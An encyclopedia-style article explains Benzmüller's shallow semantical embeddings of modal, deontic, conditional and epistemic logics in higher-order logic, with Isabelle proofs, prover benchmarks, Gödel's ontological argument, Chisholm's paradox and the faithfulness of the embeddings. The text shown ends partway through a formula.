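# Christoph Benzmüller's shallow semantical embeddings of non-classical logics in higher-order logic

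## Modal logic written inside higher-order logic

Classical logic has connectives for "not", "and", "or" and "if", and every sentence in it is either true or false. Many arguments need further operators. Modal logic adds necessity and possibility, deontic logic adds obligation and permission, and epistemic logic adds knowledge. Researchers in theorem proving call these and many other systems non-classical logics. Shallow semantical embedding is a technique for reasoning in them by computer without writing a new program for each one. The user defines the operators of the non-classical logic inside a very expressive classical logic, then runs existing theorem provers for the classical logic. Christoph Benzmüller, a computer scientist at the University of Bamberg and the Freie Universität Berlin, has developed the technique since around 2007, at first with Lawrence Paulson of the University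 of Cambridge. LogiKEy, a framework for machine reasoning with explicit ethical and legal rules, is built on this technique.

A shortage of reasoning software motivated the embeddings. In *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction*, Benzmüller (2017) found many tools for propositional modal logics, which have no quantifiers, but only a handful for first-order modal logic, whose quantifiers range over individuals. For higher-order modal logic, which also quantifies over properties, he knew of no practical prover before the embeddings. Applications make the shortage worse because they often need a particular variant of a logic, such as one with certain axioms or one with the same individuals in every possible world. Steen, Wisniewski and Benzmüller (2016) note in their *Tutorial on Reasoning in Expressive Non-Classical Logics with Isabelle/HOL* that a prover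 with one logic built into it cannot easily switch to another. Developers of the embeddings wrote both papers, so neither assessment is independent.

### Higher-order logic and its tools

The classical logic used in these embeddings is higher-order logic (HOL), which Alonzo Church published in 1940 as the simple theory of types. Every expression in HOL has a type. The types include bool for truth values, types for whatever individuals one wants to discuss, and, for any two types α and β, a type α ⇒ β of functions from α to β. A property of individuals is a function of type individual ⇒ bool, which returns "true" for the individuals that have the property.

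HOL uses lambda-abstraction to write functions without naming them. The term λn. n > 3 stands for the property of being greater than three. Applied to 5, it reduces to 5 > 3 by β-reduction, which substitutes the argument for the bound variable. HOL can also quantify over properties and functions, which first-order logic cannot do. For example, "Whatever is true of a is true of b" becomes ∀P. P a → P b, where P ranges over properties. The types prevent Russell's paradox, since no function can take itself as an argument.

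HOL is undecidable, so no algorithm can determine for every formula whether it is valid. It does have complete proof systems under Henkin semantics, which allows models whose domains leave out some properties and functions.

Most of the embeddings are written in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which the user writes definitions and theorems and Isabelle checks each step of the proofs. Its Sledgehammer command sends external automatic provers a goal, along with lemmas that look relevant. Paulson, in *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer*, explains that the translations it uses to do this are not sound. This does no harm, because the answer comes back as a proof script that Isabelle must check. Nitpick instead searches for finite models in which a conjecture fails, so it can't help with logics that have only infinite models. Benzmüller (2025), in *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*,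 gives the example of T-STIT, a logic of agency and time.

### The definitions

The standard semantics of modal logic uses possible worlds. A model consists of a set W of worlds, an accessibility relation R between them, and a valuation V that specifies the worlds at which each atomic sentence is true. Each formula is true or false at a given world. The negation ¬φ is true at w when φ is not true at w. The formula □φ ("necessarily φ") is true at w when φ is true at every world v with R w v. The meaning of R depends on the application. For knowledge, R w v can mean that the agent at w cannot rule out v. For obligation, it can mean that everything obligatory at w is done at v. A formula is valid when it is true at every world of every model.

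The embedding represents truth at a world as function application. It declares a type of worlds in HOL and treats a modal formula as a function of type world ⇒ bool, that is, a property of worlds. An atomic sentence such as "it is raining" becomes a constant of that type, and the accessibility relation R becomes a constant of type world ⇒ world ⇒ bool. The definitions of the connectives follow from the truth conditions just given.

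| Modal logic | Definition in HOL |
|---|---|
| ¬φ | λw. ¬(φ w) |
| φ → ψ | λw. φ w → ψ w |
| □φ | λw. ∀v. R w v → φ v |
| ⌊φ⌋, "φ is valid" | ∀w. φ w |

The connectives on the left belong to modal logic, the object logic, and those on the right belong to HOL, the metalogic. Both can use the same symbols because their types differ. For example, HOL's ¬ applies to a truth value, while the modal ¬ applies to a function on worlds. The remaining connectives are abbreviations, such as ◇φ ("possibly φ") for ¬□¬φ, which unfolds to λw. ∃v. R w v ∧ φ v.

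These four lines are the whole of K, the weakest of the standard modal logics, as Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) stress in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*. Textbooks usually present K by an axiom schema, □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), and a rule of necessitation, which allows the step from a theorem φ to □φ. In the embedding nobody has to postulate either. At a world w the schema unfolds to

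(∀v. R w v → (φ v → ψ v)) → ((∀v. R w v → φ v) → (∀v. R w v → ψ v)),

which is a plain truth about quantifiers and "if". Necessitation is easier still: if φ holds at all worlds, it holds at all worlds accessible from w.

The embedding uses definitions instead of axioms. A definition only names something HOL could already express, so unlike a new axiom, it cannot contradict what is already there. If HOL is consistent, HOL with the embedding is too. Any risk of inconsistency therefore lies in the assumptions a user adds, and *Many Logics, One Methodology* (Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto, 2026) counts it as an advantage that these stay open to inspection.

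Stronger modal logics do need an assumption, namely a condition on R. Each of the following schemata corresponds to one such frame condition.

| Schema | Name | Condition on R |
|---|---|---|
| □φ → φ | T | reflexive: every world is accessible from itself |
| φ → □◇φ | B | symmetric |
| □φ → ◇φ | D | serial: some world is accessible from every world |
| □φ → □□φ | 4 | transitive |
| ◇φ → □◇φ | 5 | Euclidean: worlds accessible from the same world are accessible from each other |

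Requiring R to be reflexive and transitive gives the logic S4, and also requiring symmetry gives S5. Each choice takes one line in the Isabelle file. S5 can also be embedded more simply, without R, by defining □φ as λw. ∀v. φ v, which means that φ is true at all worlds.

Logicians had connected modal and classical logic in this way long before. The standard translation recursively rewrites a modal formula in first-order logic, keeping track of the current world. It translates □φ at w as "for every v, if R w v, then" followed by the translation of φ at v. Tools such as MSPASS ran this procedure as a separate program and passed the result to a first-order prover. The embedding produces the same formulas. For example, the validity of □(φ ∧ ψ) unfolds to ∀w. ∀v. R w v → (φ v ∧ ψ v). But the translation now happens inside HOL, by unfolding definitions and β-reduction, so no external program has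 to be trusted with it.

The undecidability of HOL as a whole need not matter for a given modal problem. In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) use the same example to answer the objection that an undecidable logic is a strange host for propositional modal logic, which is decidable. The example's unfolded form lies in the guarded fragment, a decidable part of first-order logic, and the HOL provers pass such problems on to specialised solvers. This does not settle how fast the provers are.

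### A worked example: □φ → φ and reflexivity

Because the translation happens within HOL, one can also quantify over φ and make claims about the modal logic itself. Take the schema T, the principle that whatever is necessary is true. The claim is that ⌊□φ → φ⌋ holds for all φ exactly when R is reflexive. Unfolding the definitions one at a time gives:

```
⌊□φ → φ⌋
  =  ∀w. (□φ → φ) w                      (validity)
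  =  ∀w. (□φ) w → φ w                    (modal →)
  =  ∀w. (∀v. R w v → φ v) → φ w         (□)
```

Suppose first that R is reflexive. Take any φ and any world w, and assume ∀v. R w v → φ v. Setting v to w gives R w w → φ w. Since R is reflexive, R w w holds, so φ w follows.

For the other direction, suppose the last line holds for every φ, and fix a world w. Let φ be the property λv. R w v, "being accessible from w". The condition ∀v. R w v → φ v then becomes ∀v. R w v → R w v, which is true. So φ w holds, and φ w is R w w. Since w was arbitrary, R is reflexive.

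The proof depends on choosing λv. R w v as φ. It needs the schema for all φ, since a single instance can be valid on every frame, for example when φ is true at every world. The HOL term λv. R w v refers to a particular world w, which a formula of ordinary modal logic cannot do. A textbook proof gets the same effect by choosing a valuation that makes an atomic sentence p true at exactly the worlds accessible from w, then applying the schema to p.

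When R is not reflexive, two worlds are enough for a countermodel to □φ → φ. Suppose the worlds are a and b, b is the only world accessible from either, and φ is true only at b. Then □φ is true at a because φ is true at b, but φ is false at a, so □φ → φ fails there. Schema D still holds on this frame because each world has an accessible world. This combination suits deontic logic, where □φ means that φ ought to be the case, because what ought to be the case is permitted but may not actually be the case.

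In *Exploring Properties of Normal Multimodal Logics in Simple Type Theory with Leo-II*, the paper that opened the programme, Benzmüller and Paulson gave the equivalence to LEO-II, a higher-order prover that works with the first-order prover E. The provers proved it in 0.068 seconds on a notebook computer, and the matching result for schema 4 and transitivity in 0.193 seconds. Proving both equivalences as one statement took 2.329 seconds, and E generated 21,769 clauses, although each direction alone took about 0.04 seconds.

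Benzmüller and Paulson also asked whether there is any relation R for which T is valid. This less directed question was harder because LEO-II had to guess a relation, which E's first-order methods cannot do. LEO-II tried a generalised form of equality, and the proof took 0.456 seconds. All of these results are textbook facts, and Benzmüller and Paulson did not expect their provers to compete with specialist modal provers on hard problems. The experiment did show that a general-purpose prover, given a few definitions, can prove things about a modal logic as well as in it.

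Nitpick handles false conjectures by searching for countermodels. When Benzmüller used it to test whether reflexivity alone is enough for schema 4, it found a countermodel with three worlds. The world w₃ has access to itself and w₁, w₁ has access to all three worlds, and w₂ has access only to itself. φ is true everywhere except at w₂. □φ is therefore true at w₃ but false at w₁, which has access to w₂. Since w₃ has access to w₁, □□φ is false at w₃.

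### Shallow and deep embedding

The embedding described so far is shallow because the modal formula □φ *is* the HOL function λw. ∀v. R w v → φ v. A deep embedding keeps the formula and its meaning apart. There one first declares a datatype of formulas, built from atoms with constructors for negation, implication and box. Box φ is then a piece of data, a tree with "Box" at its root and φ beneath it, and has no truth value of its own. A separate recursive function assigns truth values, with this clause for the box:

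⟨W, R, V⟩, w ⊨ Box φ  if and only if  ⟨W, R, V⟩, v ⊨ φ for every v in W with R w v.

The condition is the same in both styles, but the objects are different. The formulas p ∧ q and q ∧ p are distinct in the deep style but identical in the shallow style, because they are true at the same worlds and HOL identifies functions that agree on every argument. So one cannot count the boxes in a shallow formula or prove something by induction on its structure. The quantifier ∀φ ranges over formulas in a deep embedding, but in a shallow one it ranges over all the properties of worlds that the HOL model contains, whether or not a modal formula expresses them.

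The shallow form loses the syntax but gives the provers a goal with one less layer. Benzmüller compared it with the deep form on 38 true statements about propositional modal logic. Sledgehammer proved 36 of them in the shallow form used here (called minimal because a formula depends only on the current world) and 33 in the deep form. Nitpick refuted all five false statements in both. The advantage is modest, and Benzmüller compiled the small set of problems himself, but the result is what one would expect from the shorter formulas.

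### From Brown's encoding to LogiKEy

The idea of treating modal logic as part of type theory is older than Benzmüller's work. Benzmüller and Paulson credit Daniel Gallin with apparently the first mention of it, and they started from Chad Brown's 2005 talk in Nancy on encoding hybrid logic in HOL. Hybrid logic extends modal logic with ways to refer to particular worlds, including nominals, which are propositions true at exactly one world. Brown's box takes the accessibility relation R as an argument, whereas John Harrison's shallow embedding of a temporal logic fixes the relation as ≤ on the natural numbers. With R as an argument, one can use several boxes side by side, such as one for each agent's knowledge, and state theorems about all relations R, such as the one about reflexivity.

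The work began around 2007 as a side project of LEO-II's development, and the first joint paper appeared in 2008. Benzmüller and Paulson's *Quantified Multimodal Logics in Simple Type Theory* (2009) added quantifiers over individuals and propositions and gave a pen-and-paper proof of soundness and completeness; its journal version followed in 2013. *Multimodal and intuitionistic logics in simple type theory* (2010) extended the method to propositional intuitionistic logic, which rejects the law of excluded middle.

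LogiKEy, short for "Logic and Knowledge Engineering Framework and Methodology", builds on these embeddings in four layers. The bottom layer, L0, is the metalogic HOL. L1 contains the object logics and their combinations, each a set of definitions like those for K. L2 contains domain theories written in those logics, such as a formal version of data-protection rules. L3 contains the applications, such as a smart home that has to check whether its handling of personal data complies with those rules. The 2019 framework paper proposes a separate ethical reasoner that assesses the actions an AI planner suggests before the system carries them out.

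Each layer depends on the ones below it, so a problem in one layer may require revising a lower one. If a formalised rule has an absurd consequence in a concrete case at L3, the fault may lie in the wording of the rule at L2 or in the logic chosen at L1. In most systems, the logic is the only part users cannot change. Here it is a short file of definitions, so users can change a frame condition or replace the whole logic, then rerun the same provers on the same case.

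## Quantified, conditional and deontic logics, and what the provers found

The embeddings are most useful for logics with quantifiers, or with operators that need more than a fixed accessibility relation. Each of these logics requires a few more definitions in HOL.

### Quantifiers over individuals

"Everything is P" has two readings in modal logic. The possibilist reading covers every possible individual, and the actualist reading covers only those that exist at the world in question. In the embedding, a property of individuals has type individual ⇒ world ⇒ bool, since an individual may have it at one world and lack it at another. The two quantifiers are then:

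```
possibilist   ∀x. φ x    :=  λw. ∀x. φ x w
actualist     ∀ᴱx. φ x   :=  λw. ∀x. existsAt x w → φ x w
```

The Barcan formula, ∀x □P x → □∀x P x, separates them. With possibilist quantifiers it unfolds at a world w to

(∀x. ∀v. R w v → P x v) → (∀v. R w v → ∀x. P x v),

where the two sides differ only in the order of the quantifiers, so it is valid. With actualist quantifiers it can fail. An accessible world may contain an individual that does not exist at w, and the premise covers only the individuals at w. Conditions on existsAt give the cases in between. If individuals can disappear but never appear along R, the Barcan formula holds again.

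Steen, Sutcliffe and Benzmüller (2025), in *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems by Translation to Classical Logics*, measured how well provers handle such definitions. From QMLTP, a library of 600 problems in first-order modal logic, they used the 580 that have a single kind of box. They combined each problem with five logics (K, D, T, S4 and S5) and three kinds of domain (constant, growing and varying), which gave 8,700 test problems. A tool translated every problem into both first-order logic and HOL. They ran the provers E, Leo-III and Vampire on both translations and used Nitpick to look for countermodels to the HOL versions. For comparison, they also ran MleanCoP and nanoCoP-M, the two strongest provers built specifically for modal logic. Each run was limited to 60 seconds.

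The two native provers do not support K, which leaves 6,960 problems on which to compare them with the translations:

| Systems | Theorems proved | Conjectures refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Best single system on a translation | 3,345 (Vampire, first-order) | 2,385 (Nitpick, HOL) |
| Best single native prover | 3,338 (MleanCoP) | 1,606 (nanoCoP-M) |
| All systems on the HOL translation | 3,455 | 2,385 |
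| All systems on the first-order translation | 3,435 | 1,910 |
| Both native provers | 3,419 | 1,645 |

The native provers and the translations are nearly tied at proving theorems, though the native prover MleanCoP proved the most in eight of the twelve combinations of logic and domain. The translations are clearly better at refuting conjectures, mostly because of Nitpick. The first-order translation proves almost as many theorems as the HOL one, so the reasons to use HOL on first-order problems are countermodels and flexibility. The HOL systems solved all 20 problems with several kinds of box, while the native provers solved 17 of the 19 they support.

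Translation adds "clutter" that makes problems harder, according to slides from the TPTP project, which maintains standard problem collections and file formats for provers. In the unfolded Barcan formula, P gains a world argument, and each box adds a variable and a condition on R. Actualist quantifiers each add an existence condition. The results fit this explanation. MleanCoP beat the best system using a translation by an average of 2.1% in T, 3.1% in D and 6.1% in S4. In S5, where the translation can drop R, Vampire beat MleanCoP by 9.3%.

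All three researchers had a stake in the outcome. Steen and Benzmüller developed Leo-III, Steen wrote the translation tool, and Sutcliffe runs TPTP. The problem set is also unusual, since 245 of its 600 problems encode intuitionistic problems and 80 contain no modal operator. Running the systems side by side did expose errors, however. The two native provers contradicted each other on 11 problems, and Steen and colleagues traced the conflict to an apparent fault in nanoCoP-M. They removed only those 11 results, so nanoCoP-M's figures may still be slightly too high.

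### Higher-order modal logic and Gödel's God

Quantifying over properties needs no new clause, because the variable x in the definitions above takes the type of a property. Higher-order modal logic has no standard semantics, but an embedding makes the choice of semantics explicit in its definitions. Steen and Sutcliffe (2025), in *TPTP World Infrastructure for Non-classical Logics*, found several competing systems in the literature and left the choice to each prover.

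The best-known application is Kurt Gödel's argument, in notes from 1970, that God necessarily exists. Gödel takes "positive" as an undefined property of properties and calls a being God-like if it has every positive property. The proof also needs two definitions:

```
φ is an essence of x      :=  ∀ψ. ψ x → □∀y. (φ y → ψ y)
x has necessary existence :=  ∀φ. (φ is an essence of x) → □∃y. φ y
```

An essence of x thus necessarily implies every property x has, and x exists necessarily if something must have each of its essences. Three of Gödel's assumptions are enough for a contradiction:

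1. A property and its negation are never both positive.
2. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that one is positive too.
3. Necessary existence is positive.

Nothing has the empty property, λx. x ≠ x, at any world. It therefore implies every property, because nothing can have it and lack the other. This makes it an essence of every individual by Gödel's definition.

Suppose that some x has necessary existence at a world w. Since the empty property is an essence of x, every world accessible from w contains something that has it. Nothing has the empty property in any world, so no world is accessible from w. Every formula □φ is then vacuously true at w, so necessary existence necessarily implies every property there. By assumptions 3 and 2, every property is positive at w, including some property and its negation, which contradicts assumption 1.

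So nothing has necessary existence at any world. Necessary existence is therefore itself an empty property, and it necessarily implies every property at every world. Assumptions 3 and 2 again make every property positive, which contradicts assumption 1, so the assumptions are inconsistent.

The derivation puts no condition on R, so the logic K is already enough to produce the inconsistency. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019) add in *Computer Science and Metaphysics* that it arises with or without the Barcan formula.

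LEO-II found the contradiction automatically in 2013. The difficult step is to think of the empty property, λx. x ≠ x. According to Kirchner and colleagues, LEO-II found this term by blind guessing. It substituted the term for a property variable, although nothing in the formulas it was matching suggested doing so. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo recount in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016) that people then needed considerable time to understand its proof.

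The logician Dana Scott had written down a version of the argument whose definition of essence also requires x to have the property φ. Nothing has the empty property, so under this definition it is not an essence of anything, and the derivation stops at its first step. Commentators knew that Gödel's notes lacked this clause and took its absence for an oversight. The new discovery was that the assumptions contradict each other without the clause.

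Scott's version is consistent, since Nitpick finds a model of it. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo used LEO-II and Satallax, another higher-order prover, to prove its theorems in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013). Every step except the last can be proved in K, and the last needs only a symmetric accessibility relation, not the full strength of S5. The provers also confirmed the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel's earlier objection that Scott's assumptions imply φ → □φ for every φ, which means that whatever is true is necessarily true. This consequence, called modal collapse, led several philosophers to propose weaker assumptions.

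In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) ported thirty Isabelle files on these arguments to Lean, another proof assistant, and turned their steps into a benchmark of 294 theorems. Six automatic provers together proved 227 of them within ten seconds each. A sixty-second limit added only five more. Settings mattered much more than time. Zipperposition proved 101 theorems in a single mode and 213 with the mix of strategies its developers recommend. The benchmark also contains 45 statements that the Isabelle files refute or leave open, and no prover reported a proof of any of them. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) has since settled the ten open ones.

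### Conditionals

The implication φ → ψ is true whenever φ is false, which makes it a poor rendering of "if the match were struck, it would light". Conditional logics use a separate connective, φ > ψ. One common semantics has a selection function f, which picks out for each world w and each proposition φ the worlds that matter for the supposition that φ. These might be the worlds most like w in which φ is true. The conditional is true at w if ψ is true at all of them:

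```
φ > ψ  :=  λw. ∀v. f w φ v → ψ v
```

This is the clause for □ψ with f w φ in place of R w. A single accessibility relation is not enough, because the relevant worlds change with the antecedent. The function f must therefore take as an argument a whole proposition, which is a function from worlds to truth values. HOL allows this directly, whereas in first-order logic a function can apply only to individuals. Antecedents true at exactly the same worlds always select the same worlds, because HOL treats them as equal.

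Conditions on f determine particular conditional logics, just as conditions on R determine modal ones. For example, the principle (φ > ψ) → (φ → ψ), which allows ψ to be inferred from a conditional and its antecedent, holds for all φ and ψ exactly when f w φ contains w whenever φ is true at w. The proof that this condition is necessary resembles the one for schema T and reflexivity. Let ψ be f w φ. Then φ > ψ is trivially true at w, so if φ is true at w, ψ is too, which means that f w φ contains w. In their 2019 framework paper, Benzmüller and colleagues refer to earlier embeddings of logics with selection functions.

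### Obligations and Chisholm's paradox

Standard deontic logic is the modal logic with schema D, with the box now written O for "ought". The schema rules out that both φ and ¬φ ought to be the case. Roderick Chisholm found four ordinary sentences that this logic cannot represent:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be the case that Jones lets them know in advance if he goes.
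3. If Jones stays at home, he ought not to tell them that he is on his way.
4. Jones stays at home.

The sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", sentences 1 and 4 become Og and ¬g. The other two can each place O outside or inside the conditional. Benzmüller and colleagues, in their chapter on teaching logic, report what Isabelle's tools find for the four combinations:

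| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | The four sentences are inconsistent |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both of these redundancies |

The top row follows the English most closely. In that row, Og and O(g → t) imply Ot, while ¬g and ¬g → O¬t imply O¬t. Ot and O¬t together contradict schema D.

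The trouble lies in having one set of ideal worlds for every purpose. Jones goes in all of them, so they cannot settle what he should do if he stays at home. A dyadic deontic logic replaces O with an operator ○(ψ/φ), "ψ is obligatory given φ". In Lennart Åqvist's system E, R v u means that the world v is at least as good as u, and the obligation holds if ψ is true at all the best φ-worlds:

```
○(ψ/φ)  :=  λw. ∀v. (φ v ∧ (∀u. φ u → R v u)) → ψ v
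```

The condition φ appears twice, once to require that v is a φ-world and once to compare v with every other φ-world, so the operator depends on the whole proposition φ and not just its truth value at w. Unlike with the selection function, φ no longer appears as an argument once the definition is unfolded, and for an atomic φ the result is an ordinary first-order formula.

Chisholm's sentences become ○(g/⊤), ○(t/g), ○(¬t/¬g) and ¬g, where ⊤ is a sentence that is always true. Three worlds are enough to make them all true. In the best world Jones goes and tells his neighbours he is coming. In the second best, which is the actual world, he does neither, and in the worst he tells them but stays at home. The first three sentences are true because Jones goes in the best world overall, tells in the best world where he goes, and does not tell in the best world where he stays at home. The fourth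 is true because he stays at home in the actual world. Swapping the ranks of the two lower worlds makes the third sentence false and leaves the other three true, so the third no longer follows from them.

The same pattern occurs in law. Benzmüller and colleagues took two rules from the EU's data protection regulation: personal data must be processed lawfully, and data processed unlawfully must be erased. They added an agreement that requires a company to keep lawfully processed data, and the fact that some data was processed unlawfully. In standard deontic logic, Isabelle derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds, along with an obligation to kill Mary, a person in the example. The version in system E did not have this problem. They acknowledge that a prover isn't needed to show that system E can handle such cases. They wanted to test whether an implementation with quantifiers would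 be usable in practice, though one small example provides only limited evidence.

They also used the provers to study system E itself. If R is transitive, a principle called CV holds: whatever is obligatory given φ stays obligatory given φ and ξ, provided that ξ is permitted given φ. Isabelle proved this automatically, and Nitpick found a countermodel to the converse. The Isabelle statement of the converse assumes CV only for one fixed choice of propositions, which makes it easier to refute than the full claim, but the full claim also fails. In a model with two worlds, each at least as good as the other but neither at least as good as itself, R is not transitive. Yet no world counts as best for any φ, so every conditional obligation holds vacuously and CV always holds.

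More recent work applies deontic embeddings to rights. Benzmüller and colleagues (2026) cite a formalisation of mental privacy that combines logics used for the right to privacy and for freedom of thought.

### Public announcements

Public announcement logic extends epistemic logic, which has a box Kₐ for the knowledge of each agent a. It adds the formula [!φ]ψ, which means "after a truthful public announcement of φ, ψ is true". The announcement removes every world where φ was false, so what agents know afterwards depends only on the remaining worlds.

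A function of type world ⇒ bool cannot express this. The formula "a knows that his hat is white" can be false at a world before an announcement and true at the same world after it, so the world alone does not determine its truth value. The embedding therefore gives each formula a second argument W, the set of worlds still in play:

```
Kₐ φ    :=  λW. λw. ∀v. (W v ∧ Rₐ w v) → φ W v
[!φ]ψ   :=  λW. λw. φ W w → ψ (λv. W v ∧ φ W v) w
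```

The knowledge operator ranges only over worlds in W. The announcement operator evaluates ψ with W restricted to the worlds where φ was true.

The standard test is the puzzle of the three wise men. Each wears a white or black hat and sees only the other two hats. The king announces that at least one hat is white. The first man says he does not know the colour of his own hat, the second says the same, and the third concludes that his is white. The king's announcement leaves seven of the eight possible combinations of hats. The first man would know his colour only if he saw two black hats, so his statement removes one more combination. The second man's statement removes the two remaining combinations in which the third hat is black, leaving four in which it is white.

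*Automating Public Announcement Logic with Relativized Common Knowledge* (2021) extends the embedding to common knowledge, where everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The whole puzzle can then be stated as one theorem, which the automatic provers prove. Nitpick can also display the possibilities that remain after each statement.

### Logics with only infinite models

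Nitpick has supplied countermodels or consistency checks for most of these logics, always as finite models. Benzmüller and colleagues note that finite models of HOL are always standard, meaning that their domains contain every possible property, so a finite countermodel cannot depend on an unusual choice of properties. But some logics have no finite models.

One is T-STIT, Emiliano Lorini's logic of time and agency. STIT stands for "seeing to it that", and its operators describe what agents bring about by their choices. According to *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025), Lorini also used T-STIT for obligations over time, with atomic sentences that mark violations. In T-STIT, the relation "v is in the future of w" is transitive, and every world has a future. The relation is also irreflexive, meaning that no world lies in its own future, and the completeness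 proof in *Cut-free Calculi and Relational Semantics for Temporal STIT Logics* (2019) uses this property. Together these conditions rule out finite models, because in a finite model a path that keeps moving to later worlds must eventually revisit one, and by transitivity that world would lie in its own future.

Nitpick therefore cannot refute a false conjecture in T-STIT or confirm that a set of assumptions is consistent. If it finds no model, the assumptions may be contradictory or may need infinitely many worlds. The automatic provers can still search for proofs, including a proof of a contradiction. To show consistency, the user has to define an infinite model in HOL, for instance with the natural numbers as moments and < as the future relation, and prove that it satisfies the assumptions.

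## Faithfulness: when the embedding proves exactly the right theorems

An embedding made only of definitions cannot make HOL inconsistent, but the definitions can still be wrong. Any function of the right type can be defined as a "box" in HOL, and the provers will reason correctly about that function even if it isn't the intended operator. Faithfulness rules out such mistakes. An embedding is faithful if a formula φ is valid in the object logic exactly when ⌊φ⌋ is valid in HOL, with the object logic's frame conditions, if it has any, as assumptions.

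Soundness, one direction of this equivalence, means that whatever is valid in HOL is also valid in the object logic. Without it, the provers can prove formulas that are not valid in the object logic. For example, if the simplified S5 box, λw. ∀v. φ v, were used for standard deontic logic, HOL would prove □φ → φ, meaning that every obligation is fulfilled.

Completeness is the converse, and without it the provers miss some theorems. If someone swapped the arguments of R and defined □φ as λw. ∀v. R v w → φ v, the theorems of K, T, S4 and S5 would stay the same, because reversing a relation preserves reflexivity, symmetry and transitivity. In deontic logic, however, schema D would fail. It would require every world to be accessible from some world, and seriality, which gives every world an accessible world, does not guarantee this. No prover could prove D, and Nitpick would report a countermodel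 to it even though it is valid.

An embedding can be faithful even if the user picked an unsuitable logic or formalised the premises incorrectly. A faithful embedding reproduces the object logic's defects as well as its theorems. When Isabelle derived an obligation to kill Mary from the data protection rules, the embedding was working correctly, because that obligation follows from those premises in standard deontic logic.

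### Standard and Henkin models

A model of HOL assigns a domain to every type. The domain of bool contains the two truth values, and the domain of worlds can be any non-empty set. The domain of α ⇒ β consists of functions from the domain of α to the domain of β. A standard model includes all such functions, while a Henkin model may leave some out, provided every HOL term still denotes something.

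Suppose the worlds are the natural numbers. A standard model then has uncountably many properties of worlds, one for each set of numbers, while some Henkin models have only countably many. But any Henkin model that contains R and φ must also contain λw. ∀v. R w v → φ v, which is □φ.

Faithfulness proofs use Henkin models because HOL has proof systems that are complete for them. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no sound proof system for HOL proves every formula that is valid in all standard models. A formula is valid in all Henkin models exactly when it has a proof, so faithfulness relative to these models guarantees that every valid formula of the object logic has a proof in HOL, though a prover may not find it in a reasonable time. A 2026 deep embedding of HOL in Isabelle/HOL represents the terms of HOL as data and includes a machine-checked proof that a natural-deduction calculus for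 them is sound and complete for Henkin models.

### Turning one model into another

The pen-and-paper proofs of faithfulness convert a countermodel in one logic into a countermodel in the other. For propositional modal logic, the soundness proof starts with a model ⟨W, R, V⟩ in which φ is false at some world. It then builds a HOL model that has W as its domain of worlds and interprets the constant R and the constants for atomic sentences as the modal model does. An induction on the structure of φ shows that φ is true at w in the modal model exactly when the embedded φ, applied to w, is true in the HOL model. So ⌊φ⌋ is false in the HOL model, which proves soundness by contraposition. The completeness proof starts with a Henkin model in which ⌊φ⌋ is false and takes W, R and V from it.

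Quantifiers over propositions complicate the proof of faithfulness. In their 2009 proof, Benzmüller and Paulson used modal models with an extra component P, a collection of sets of worlds over which these quantifiers range. The choice of P affects whether formulas such as □∃p p, "in every accessible world some proposition is true", are valid. HOL proves this formula by choosing `λw. True` for p. But if P contained only the empty set, no proposition would be true anywhere, and the formula would fail at any world with an accessible world. Benzmüller and Paulson therefore required P to contain, for every formula, the set of worlds where it is true. Any P taken from a Henkin model meets this requirement, because every term has a denotation in the model. Converting a modal model into a Henkin model requires a stronger condition, that P be a possible HOL domain. *Proofs Without Nominals* adds this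 condition for higher-order modal logic; propositional and first-order modal logic do not need it.

In *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018) applied the method to Carmo and Jones's logic of conditional obligation. Its models have a function ob, which takes a set of worlds as context and returns the sets of worlds that are obligatory in that context. The formula ○(ψ/φ) is true if the set of ψ-worlds is among those that ob returns for the set of φ-worlds. Five conditions restrict ob, and three more restrict two functions that give the actual and potential versions of a world. The embedding states all eight conditions as HOL axioms. They proved that a formula is valid in Carmo and Jones's logic exactly when its embedded version follows from these axioms in HOL.

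The completeness proof omits a step. Benzmüller and colleagues read ob off a Henkin model and call it "straightforward (but tedious)" to check that the result satisfies the required conditions. One condition requires that if Y and Z have the same worlds in common with X, then either both are obligatory in context X or neither is. But a Henkin model may contain Y and not Z, in which case it contains no information about whether Z is obligatory. Completing the proof requires extending ob to the missing sets and checking that all the conditions still hold. The theorem may well be true, but a proof assistant would not accept the written proof without this step.

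### Three embeddings in one Isabelle theory

In 2025 Benzmüller moved the argument for propositional modal logic into Isabelle. To compare an embedding with the object logic, Isabelle needs a definition of the object logic too, so he defined a deep embedding alongside two shallow ones. In the maximal shallow embedding, a formula takes as arguments the whole model (the set of worlds W, the relation R and the valuation V) and the current world w. In the minimal one, it takes only w, and R and V are constants of HOL, written R₀ and V₀ in the table to distinguish them from variables.

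| | Deep: condition for truth at w in ⟨W, R, V⟩ | Maximal shallow | Minimal shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| atom a | V a w | λW R V w. V a w | λw. V₀ a w |
| ¬φ | φ is not true at w | λW R V w. ¬(φ W R V w) | λw. ¬(φ w) |
| □φ | φ is true at every v in W with R w v | λW R V w. ∀v. (W v ∧ R w v) → φ W R V v | λw. ∀v. R₀ w v → φ v |

The maximal definitions pass W, R and V along unchanged, so the minimal version can drop them. Logics that change part of the model need an embedding between the two that keeps that part as an argument. In public announcement logic, for example, that part is the set of worlds.

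Two recursive functions translate each deep formula φ into its maximal version φˢ and its minimal version φᵐ. Isabelle then proves:

```
⟨W, R, V⟩, w ⊨ φ              ↔   φˢ W R V w     for all W, R, V and all w in W
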